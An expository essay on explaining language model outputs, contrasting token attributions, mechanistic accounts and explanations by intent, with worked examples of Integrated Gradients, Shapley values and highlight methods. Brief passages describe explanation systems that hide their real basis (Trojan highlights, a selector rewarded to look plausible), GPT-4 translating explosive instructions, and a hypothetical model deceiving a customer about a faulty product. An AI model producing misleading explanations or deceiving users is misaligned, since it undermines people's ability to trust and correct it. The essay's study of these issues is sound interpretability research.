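# Must an explanation of a model's output describe its intent and internal reasoning, or are token attributions enough?

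## Three kinds of explanation and the claim in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It produces an answer one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by a calculation over billions of stored numbers. An automatic training process adjusted those numbers until the program predicted text well, so no engineer wrote the rules that lead from a particular question to its answer. An explanation of an output is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the model produced it. Developers want explanations so they can find faults, and users want them so they can judge whether to trust an answer. People affected by a decision may want an explanation so they can dispute it.

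A model's output can be explained in three ways. A token attribution scores each word or word fragment of the input for its influence on the output. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal steps by which the model computed the output. An explanation by intent cites what the model believed and was aiming at, much as one would explain a person's actions. Token attributions are the easiest to produce, and researchers disagree about whether they are enough. Critics say that a list of scores omits the model's reasoning, and that a proper explanation must describe the internal computation, the intent behind the output, or both.

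### How a language model produces an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin".

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between token positions: a head computes a set of weights over the positions in the text, then uses those weights to mix information from them, so that the position of "is" can receive something from the position of "Dallas". A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then processes each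 position separately. Both components add their results to the vectors they received. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, layer ℓ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter the layer, $h'_\ell$ for the vectors after attention, and $h_\ell$ for the vectors that leave it. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) These vectors are the model's activations. They change with every text, while the stored numbers from training stay fixed. Since each component only adds to a running total, a researcher can ask what one particular head or layer contributed.

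After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The software picks a token, here "Austin", appends it to the text, and repeats the whole procedure for each later token.

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a recognisable concept such as Texas. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

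### One answer, explained three ways

A token attribution for "Austin" would give each token in the prompt a numerical score. The scores would probably be high for "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and low for "Fact" and "the". These scores alone are informative, because a developer who saw most of the score fall on "Fact" would have reason to suspect a fault.

The word "Texas" cannot appear in that row, because it isn't in the prompt. A person answering the question would normally think of Texas first, and Lindsey and colleagues found that something similar happened inside the model. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a shortcut ran alongside these steps. They traced the path in a substitute model that is easier to interpret, then checked it by intervening on the original model. *ADAG* (2026) contains a graph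 of the same kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weights model, on nearly the same question.

An explanation by intent might be that the model believed that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and was trying to give a true answer. A rival explanation is that the model had the same beliefs but was trying to continue the text in the most likely way. Both lead to "Austin" here. But if the prompt followed a page of confident falsehoods about geography, a system aiming at truth should still name Austin, while a system aiming at a likely continuation might well name somewhere else.

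### Where the scores come from

Several families of methods produce token scores. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives a current list of them.

Deletion methods remove a token, mask it or replace it with another, then run the model again and record how far the probability of "Austin" falls. But "the capital of the state containing is" resembles little in the model's training data. Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the output may then change because the text is broken, regardless of what the removed word contributed.

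Gradient methods leave the text intact. They compute how fast the output would change if a token's embedding changed very slightly, which takes a single backward pass. A large gradient means the output is sensitive to that token. But a token can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at x = 1 and staying flat after that. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the method attributes none of the change to x, even though x alone caused it.

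Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from a blank input to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the output to be explained, such as the probability of "Austin". The input x is the list of all the numbers in the prompt's embeddings, and $x_i$ is one of those numbers. The baseline x′ is a reference input that represents the absence of information; for text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings made entirely of zeros. As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves along a straight line from the baseline to the prompt. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient, the rate at which F changes with $x_i$ at that point on the line. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between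 $x_i$ and its baseline value. A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half, so the average is one half. The difference is 2, so x receives the correct score of 1.

The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the prompt and the output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line, and users can check whether there were enough points by testing for completeness. The method can reveal faults in a model. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues studied a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and found that the word "charles" was pushing it towards "yes or no".

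Attribution scores depend on the choice of baseline, the input used for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, works through the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). As a crude picture of the Dallas prompt, suppose x₁ is 1 when "capital" is present and x₂ is 1 when "Dallas" is present. From the baseline (0, 0), where both are absent, Integrated Gradients gives each a score of one half. From the baseline (1, 0), where "capital" is already present, "Dallas" gets the full score of 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

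Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For text, the procedure adds tokens one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the tokens, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty tokens, so the popular SHAP methods mostly approximate the values. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values sum to the total change in the output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ alone determines the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero unless both numbers increase.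 Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

LIME, a local surrogate method, makes many altered copies of the prompt, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to the results. The weights serve as the scores. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, but its scores depend on which copies it tries. Some researchers have instead read scores off the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. These weights show where an attention head drew information from, but a token can also influence the output by other routes.

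Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions about what it means for a token to be absent or what to compare the prompt with. They want researchers to report these assumptions along with the scores.

Most of these methods began with models that give a single output, such as a label for an image. A language model gives a new output at every step, so Huang and Chan score the tokens against the logit of the next token each time and then combine the results. An answer therefore has one row of scores for each of its tokens, and in later rows the model's own earlier words can be among the influences.

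### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents how the model produced its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge assumes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but misrepresents that reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

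An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Sun therefore treats utility, the help an explanation gives its users, as a third quality to measure separately.

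People therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by finding it reasonable. Anyone who knows some geography will approve of a heat-map (a display of token scores as colours) that highlights "capital" and "Dallas", even if the model relied on something else. The same caution applies to the path through Texas, which is what a person expects to find, and to any story about the model's intent. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from tests on the model, and researchers have proposed several competing ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to pass such tests perfectly, because every explanation simplifies. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, which would describe how accurate a method is for particular models and inputs.

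### The claim, taken apart

"Token attributions are not enough" can mean any of three things:

1. Token scores leave out the reasoning that leads from the input to the output.
2. A faithful explanation must describe the model's internal structure.
3. A faithful explanation must describe the model's intent, the beliefs and goals that produced the output.

A person can accept some of these kinds of explanation and reject the others. Someone who finds token scores too thin might accept a rule about behaviour, such as "the model names the capital of whichever state contains the city". That rule provides much more information than a row of scores and can be tested on other cities, but it describes nothing inside the model. A person can also be interested in intent without having to look inside the model. In a paper on how to interpret AI systems, the philosopher David Chalmers recalls two programmes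 from the 1970s for working out a person's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts.

Barez and colleagues hold that token scores leave out the reasoning, writing that attribution methods identify the inputs that matter without necessarily revealing how the model uses them. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise concede that their own method does not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". Other researchers take the opposing view and present heat-maps as faithful explanations in their own right. Jacovi and Goldberg, who don't endorse this view, say it relies on the assumptions that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If a model worked that way, its reasoning would amount to a sum and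 the scores would be a fair record of it. The Dallas prompt fits the independence assumption poorly, since "Dallas" gives little reason to answer "Austin" unless "capital" is there too.

Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis necessary when someone has to verify how a model produces a behaviour, uncover an aim that isn't apparent from its outputs, or show that it lacks some ability, but they regard less intensive methods as adequate for much everyday debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, require attributions to be independent of internal structure. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, two networks that give the same output on every input must also receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. A model that had memorised "Dallas, Austin" and one that first inferred Texas would therefore get identical attributions, provided that they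 also agreed on all other inputs. This is useful for someone who wants to know which words contributed to the output, but a drawback for someone who wants to know whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the plainest defense of the demand for intent. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". An explanation must give the full statement and also say whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, defend a different requirement, without crediting models with real beliefs. They argue that people attribute beliefs and goals to a model as soon as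 they see an explanation, so an explanation that is accurate about causes can still mislead if the model does not behave as those beliefs and goals imply.

Some researchers doubt that there is a fact for such an explanation to report. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many different sets of beliefs and goals may predict a model's behaviour equally well, and that nothing may settle which of them it really has. Other researchers set that question aside and ask whether talk of beliefs helps predict what a model will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call beliefs, intentions and goals the most natural terms for this purpose, and derive limits on how well an agent's behaviour in new situations can be predicted from behavioural evidence alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior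 in Language Models*, tested this directly by giving a range of models 16 differently worded requests about the same uncertain fact. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, which they interpreted as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were good for highly capable models and much poorer for weaker ones.

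## The conceptual case: what people take an explanation to say about intent

When people explain someone's behaviour, they usually name its causes and credit the person with beliefs and goals. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" does both. Jacovi and Goldberg call the first causal attribution and the second social attribution, and argue that people make social attributions about machines too. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes. Someone who notices that a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form may likewise conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, though it has no explicit system of beliefs.

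Jacovi and Goldberg use highlights to show how a causally accurate explanation can mislead. Highlights are a simpler version of token scores in which each input word is either marked or unmarked.

### Accurate highlights that mislead

Some text classifiers produce highlights as part of their normal operation. One network, the selector, marks certain words and blanks out the rest. Another network, the predictor, receives only the marked words and chooses a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. For an input text x, the whole system m computes

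$$m(x) = m_p\big(m_s(x)\odot x\big)$$

where $m_s$ is the selector, which outputs a mask with a one or a zero for each word, ⊙ means keeping only the words marked with a one, and $m_p$ is the predictor. Researchers have generally accepted such highlights as faithful, because nothing else in the text reaches the predictor. A user could then dispute a decision by pointing to a word that the system ignored, and a developer could tell whether an error came from picking the wrong words or from misjudging the right ones.

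Both uses assume the predictor responds to what the marked words mean, but nothing in the design guarantees that. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that works out the label by itself and encodes it in the position of the marks, near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for the other. The predictor then needs only the position to recover the label. They call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way the reader would not expect. The selector could also encode the label in the number of commas or capital letters it marks.

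Training can favour such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) considers systems that learn the selector and the predictor together, with a penalty for each extra feature marked. It proves that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best-scoring system marks at most one feature in each input. The choice of feature can encode the answer. For example, marking the first word might mean "positive" and marking the second "negative". The proof concerns the best possible score, which a real training run may never reach.

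To see whether real highlights carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, with all the words taken away. These are their results for FRESH, a method that trains the selector and the predictor one after the other:

| Dataset | Score from the mask alone (%) | Random baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
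| AG News | 35.4 | 25.0 |
| IMDB | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Electronics reviews | 58.4 | 50.0 |

The mask beat chance on all six datasets, by about 2 to 10 percentage points. Jacovi and Goldberg say that this does not prove the predictor uses the pattern of marks, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. A selector that marks only meaningful words could produce the same results if unfavourable reviews tend to put their verdict later in the text, because the marks would then fall in different places for different labels. A more decisive test would keep the pattern of marks, swap the words, and check whether the predictor's output changes.

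A highlight can also consist of sensible words and still leave out the reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose developers trained the selector to imitate human highlights, and the system wrongly labels this review negative. In the imagined data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label to positive.

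People avoid giving a country's name as their reason for such a judgement, so the selector learns to mark "disappointed" instead. But it marks that word only after "Iran" has determined the label, so "disappointed" is as reliable a signal for the predictor as "Iran" would have been. The predictor receives only the displayed word. A reader will probably conclude that the system gave too much weight to a mild complaint, when the label depended on the name of a country. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

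The example is a serious problem for highlights from a built-in selector, but less so for token attributions in general. Swapping "Iran" for "Hawaii" is a kind of deletion test, and a deletion score calculated for the whole system would pick out "Iran". In this case, a better token attribution would expose the fault without any account of the system's intent.

### Aligned faithfulness and predict-select-verify

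Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is not a sufficient standard. They propose aligned faithfulness, which also requires the model and the method to behave as readers would expect, given the intent those readers attribute to them.

They reject plausibility as a remedy. The selector in the Iran example goes wrong because its training rewarded highlights that look reasonable to people, so asking for highlights that look even more reasonable would make the problem worse.

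They propose working out what readers expect and then building a system that guarantees it. Readers might take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that went into it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision that may have drawn on the whole text. A system whose selector and predictor both learn from the final task can guarantee neither, because the selector may already have made the decision without this being visible to readers.

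Predict-select-verify aims only at the second expectation. The predictor first labels the full text, giving $\hat y = m_p(x)$. The selector then looks for a highlight h that satisfies

$$m_p(h\odot x) = \hat y$$

so the marked words alone must lead the predictor to the same label. The selector can no longer influence the decision, since the predictor has already made it. The predictor does have to cope with partly blanked-out text, so Jacovi and Goldberg use BERT, a language model that learned by filling in masked words, and give it randomly highlighted texts during further training.

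Predict-select-verify also leaves the original classifier's accuracy unchanged. By contrast, one early select-then-predict method made between 7 and 160 percent more errors on nine datasets than comparable classifiers that used the full text, although the underlying networks were not always identical.

Many highlights can pass the check, and some are useless. For example, "nice" will support a positive label for almost any review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask why the model chose one label rather than another, and look for the smallest addition to a highlight that changes the answer. In one example, BERT put a business story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology. The procedure gave developers something they could use by showing that BERT would have chosen correctly from the article's body alone, and that adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was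 enough to make it choose wrongly.

Predict-select-verify doesn't fully solve the Iran problem. Suppose the predictor labels the full review negative because of "Iran", but would also give a negative label to "disappointed" on its own. A highlight showing only "disappointed" then passes the check. It is honest evidence in the narrow sense that the word is sufficient for the label, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't promise that a highlight will contain all the evidence. But a reader who takes it for the reason behind the decision will still be wrong.

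### What readers fill in

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, set out more precisely what readers look for in an explanation. They adapt the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday categories people use to make sense of what others do. Their main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h, so it was driving at 50 when it hit a bump it could not have detected and left the road.

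In their scheme, the car's intentionality is how it represented the world, in this case taking the sign for a 50 km/h limit. (In philosophy, "intentionality" means the capacity to represent things, which is broader than intent in the everyday sense.) The intent causes are whatever shaped that representation, which here were the sign, the camera and the debris. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash without changing how the car represented anything. A contrast case is an alternative that the reader compares with the event to understand it. It may be imaginary, such as the same drive with a clean camera, or real, such as a drive down the same road last week at 20 km/h.

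Readers who don't get one of these pieces tend to supply it themselves. Token attributions provide intent causes but omit the representation, and for text they seldom make the contrast explicit. Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and "Mexican" is highlighted. One reader may think the model responded to a nationality, and wonder what it would do with "Best Indian". Another may think it responded to a type of food, and wonder about "Best fish". The highlight fits both interpretations, which lead to different expectations about other reviews.

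Explanations drawn from a model's internals can be incomplete in a different way. Suppose a method correctly finds that an image classifier represented "whiskers" when it labelled a cat as a carnivore. The reader will assume that the cat's whiskers caused this representation, but the model may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. The explanation doesn't identify what in the image caused the representation. Explanations in ordinary sentences, such as "because it has whiskers", leave this out too.

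Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, meaning one that further examples of the system's behaviour do not contradict. On this definition faithfulness is helpful but not strictly necessary, a considerable departure from aligned faithfulness. They defend the definition by pointing out that people accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct. But an explanation can meet this standard because the reader hasn't tested the examples that would contradict it. For example, someone who tried only indoor photographs of cats would never find out about the grass.

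They also analyse how a fictional reader would understand each type of explanation, so their paper is not evidence of how often real readers make these mistakes. They rely on earlier studies for that. In one, Upol Ehsan and colleagues found that both computer science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to AI systems based on explanations, and did so more strongly when the explanations were in natural language.

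### Three senses of intent

"Intent" has now meant three things. It can be the beliefs and goals that readers attribute to a model, which one could study by asking them. It can be the way the model internally represents its input. Or it can be a goal that causes the output, meaning that the model produces the output because of what the output will bring about. Jacovi and colleagues use the second meaning, and in a later version of their paper they replaced "intentionality" with "internal representation" and "intent causes" with "representation causes".

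In the Iran example, the reader thinks the model overreacted to the word "disappointed", but the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's incentive "to lie and pretend", but that incentive is part of the training procedure, which rewarded human-looking highlights. A selector could learn to produce such highlights without representing a reader, let alone trying to fool one.

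A goal in the third sense needs its own definition, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer one for AI agents in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

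In mathematical form, the main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}}\Big]$$

π is the agent's chosen course of action, $\hat\pi$ is an alternative, and U stands for the things the agent values, measured as numbers. The left side is the value the agent expects from its choice. The right side is the value it expects from the alternative when the outcomes Y are held at what they would have been under π. (The full version allows Y to be held fixed in some circumstances and not others.) Y must also contain no unnecessary outcomes, which excludes Alice's car.

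This condition refers to the agent's own beliefs and values, which are hard to observe in a real system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which checks whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

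They tried the behavioural test informally on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin instead. By the definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user medical attention. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

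In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until it saw the name, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The two replies fit both of these very different accounts of its intent.

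The behavioural definition also covers a very broad range of systems, as Ward and colleagues accept. A thermostat stops heating if something else keeps the room warm, so by this definition it would seem to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, but they say it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

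Even so, the definition helps to show what a token attribution can contain. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The outcome therefore comes after the decision, but token attributions score the prompt, which comes before the output. However accurate the scores are, they cannot specify an intention in this sense, although they may be useful evidence for one. A description of the model's internals would specify an intention only if it also covered what the output was meant to achieve. The behavioural test doesn't require examining the internals, so explaining a model's intent and explaining its mechanism are separate tasks.

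### Intent as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about beliefs and goals without first settling whether a system really has them. One can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from what its designers built it to do, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will make a good move. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a practical strategy, and that the fact that a system invites such descriptions is not evidence that it has intentions.

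The stance is justified only if it predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder report experiments that support it for highly capable models. They point out that researchers define deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming in terms of beliefs and intentions, so those categories are useful only if such descriptions predict behaviour. They also caution against assuming that models form beliefs in the way people do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* identifies two reasons why the stance is harder to apply to a language model than to a person or an animal: changing the context easily changes what the model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

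*Information That Matters* (2024) studied what people affected by automated decisions want to know and sorted their questions using a scheme close to Dennett's stances. Some people asked about parts of the system, such as its training data, and others about how it would be used. Questions about context and values fell under the intentional stance, which people also tended to adopt when they suspected that the system would disregard their values. An explanation that omits intent would leave those questions unanswered, though the answer may concern the intentions of the organisation that deployed the system.

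### The case for removing intent

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a different view of language models: the reader's habit is the problem, and explanations should correct it. It argues that treating a thermostat as if it had desires is a harmless shortcut because nobody takes the idea far, but that a language model's outputs are sophisticated enough to sustain the illusion long after it has stopped being just a convenience. The paper mainly disputes claims that chatbots are sentient or conscious, which are much stronger than the claim that a model has a representation or a goal.

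Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with the bias. Designers can build systems that behave as people expect, give explanations that lead people to a more accurate understanding of the system, or persuade people that the system has no mind. An explanation of how aeroplanes fly is an example of the third, since people who understand it don't think the aeroplane wants to stay up. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) favours the first, arguing that people will find it easier to work with machines that behave as everyday psychology predicts.

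Removing talk of intent seems right for the film-review classifier. Nothing about its behaviour requires a goal, and "the word Iran lowers the score" is simpler and more accurate than any story about prejudice. But when the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, removing talk of intent would deprive readers of a useful tool. Some would probably still interpret the system in terms of intent, with less guidance.

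### The case for mechanism

Philosophers of mechanistic explanation, including Peter Machamer, Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Stuart Glennan, explain why something happens by showing how it happens. That means finding the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Researchers break the system down into functions (decomposition), match the functions to parts (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned (recomposition). *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this work to neural networks ("XAI" is short for explainable AI).

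Rabiza's example of all three is a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers at OpenAI traced how groups of its neurons combine simple line detectors into detectors for curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy the mechanism they had inferred, and the handmade detectors responded much like the trained ones. The researchers described and checked the mechanism without referring to what the network believed or wanted.

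One objection is that a neural network is an abstract set of calculations, while a proper mechanism has physical parts. Craver's standard also requires an explanation to have no gaps. Rabiza concedes that mechanistic accounts of neural networks are "mechanism sketches", which omit the hardware on purpose, but argues that they contain enough detail to explain AI.

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and how physical hardware carries out those steps. For the Dallas prompt, the top level is naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The middle level concerns whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the pair "Dallas, Austin". The bottom level is how the chips carry out the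 computation. Rabiza's sketches belong mostly to the middle level, while Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance confines an attribution method to the top level.

None of Marr's levels is quite a statement of intent. The top level concerns why a computation suits a task, and the task may be the designer's rather than the system's. A complete account at all three levels could omit the words "belief" and "goal". A defender of intent could reply that the account would still contain the facts that make those words appropriate, much as a full description of a chess program's search contains the facts that make "it is trying to win" a good summary.

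Mechanistic explanations also have a practical drawback. Rabiza admits that an account of a network's parts may be no easier to understand, and cites evidence that lay people prefer a small set of weighted features, which is roughly what a token attribution gives them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that nobody expects a hiring committee to explain its decision by describing its members' neurons, and that "Candidate B lacks the relevant work experience" is enough. But this comparison does not straightforwardly show that explanations of a model should describe its intent, because many philosophers doubt that current algorithms have beliefs and reasons for such a sentence to describe.

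### Must the explanation supply a true intent?

Jacovi and Goldberg give good reasons why an explanation should not lead readers to attribute an intent that the model's behaviour then contradicts. A developer can meet this requirement without stating any intent, by limiting the claims in the explanation. For example, predict-select-verify guarantees that the marked words are sufficient for the label, without describing what the model believed or wanted. Letting readers try contrast cases, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend, can also correct a false impression without giving a true account of the model's goals.

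The 2022 framework comes closer to a positive requirement, since it calls for explanations that include every component readers look for, but the missing component is the model's representation of its input. Jacovi and colleagues remark that many neural networks have no symbolic system of beliefs and desires, so finding the "correct intent" may be impossible or ill-defined. They consider a coherent picture in the reader's mind worth pursuing whether or not it is philosophically correct.

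Some questions, however, are about intent, and an explanation that leaves it out doesn't answer them. Suppose a model tells a customer that a faulty product is safe, and an investigator wants to know whether this was an error or deliberate deception. The words that influenced the answer and the model's internal steps may both help the investigator, but neither answers the question until someone connects it to what the model represented as true and what the answer was meant to achieve.

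How much an explanation must contain therefore depends on what it is supposed to explain. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a similar standard for a related problem, language models' accounts of why people make the choices they do. Anyone who claims to have explained a decision should specify what they are explaining and give evidence that rules out weaker accounts that would look just as good. By that standard, an investigator who says the model deceived the customer has to rule out both that the model did not know about the fault and that it knew but had merely picked up a habit of reassuring people. A reader's sense that the explanation fits would be very weak evidence.

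## What has been proved about token scores

Some limits of token scores follow from the definitions of the methods, so anyone can check them without running a model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish between three possible faults: a badly behaved model, a bad attribution method, and altered inputs unlike the training data. They therefore wrote down properties, called axioms, that any attribution method ought to have, and looked for a method that had them.

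### Three axioms

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the real input, only if the model's output changes smoothly enough between the two. Some current language models don't meet this condition. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and its choice can switch abruptly partway along the line from baseline to prompt. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and found a large gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. Fixing the choice of sub-networks in advance made the gap much smaller.

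Linearity requires that if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker version that applies only when the model is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . Each input must then get the score it would get if its own term were the whole model.

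Implementation invariance means that networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proves this property for a newer method, points out that the comparison holds the rest of the set-up fixed. Changing the baseline can therefore change the scores without violating the property.

More than one method satisfies these axioms, even if we also require that an input with no effect score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman from the economics of cost sharing, where the scores are each participant's share of a bill. It shows that the qualifying methods add up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, and Shapley values average over paths that switch on one input at a time.

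### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the simplified version of the Dallas prompt used earlier, x₁ is 1 when "capital" is present and x₂ is 1 when "Dallas" is present. One hypothetical model outputs the product x₁x₂, so it needs both words, and another outputs the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each word helps by itself. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

For the product, the first word added changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. For the average, each word adds 1/2 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. At a fraction α of the way along the line, both inputs equal α, so the product's gradient with respect to either input is α, which averages 1/2 over the line. The gradient of the average with respect to either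 input is 1/2 everywhere.

| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Output after setting x₁ to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Removing a word with a score of 1/2 would halve the output for the average, but not for the product.

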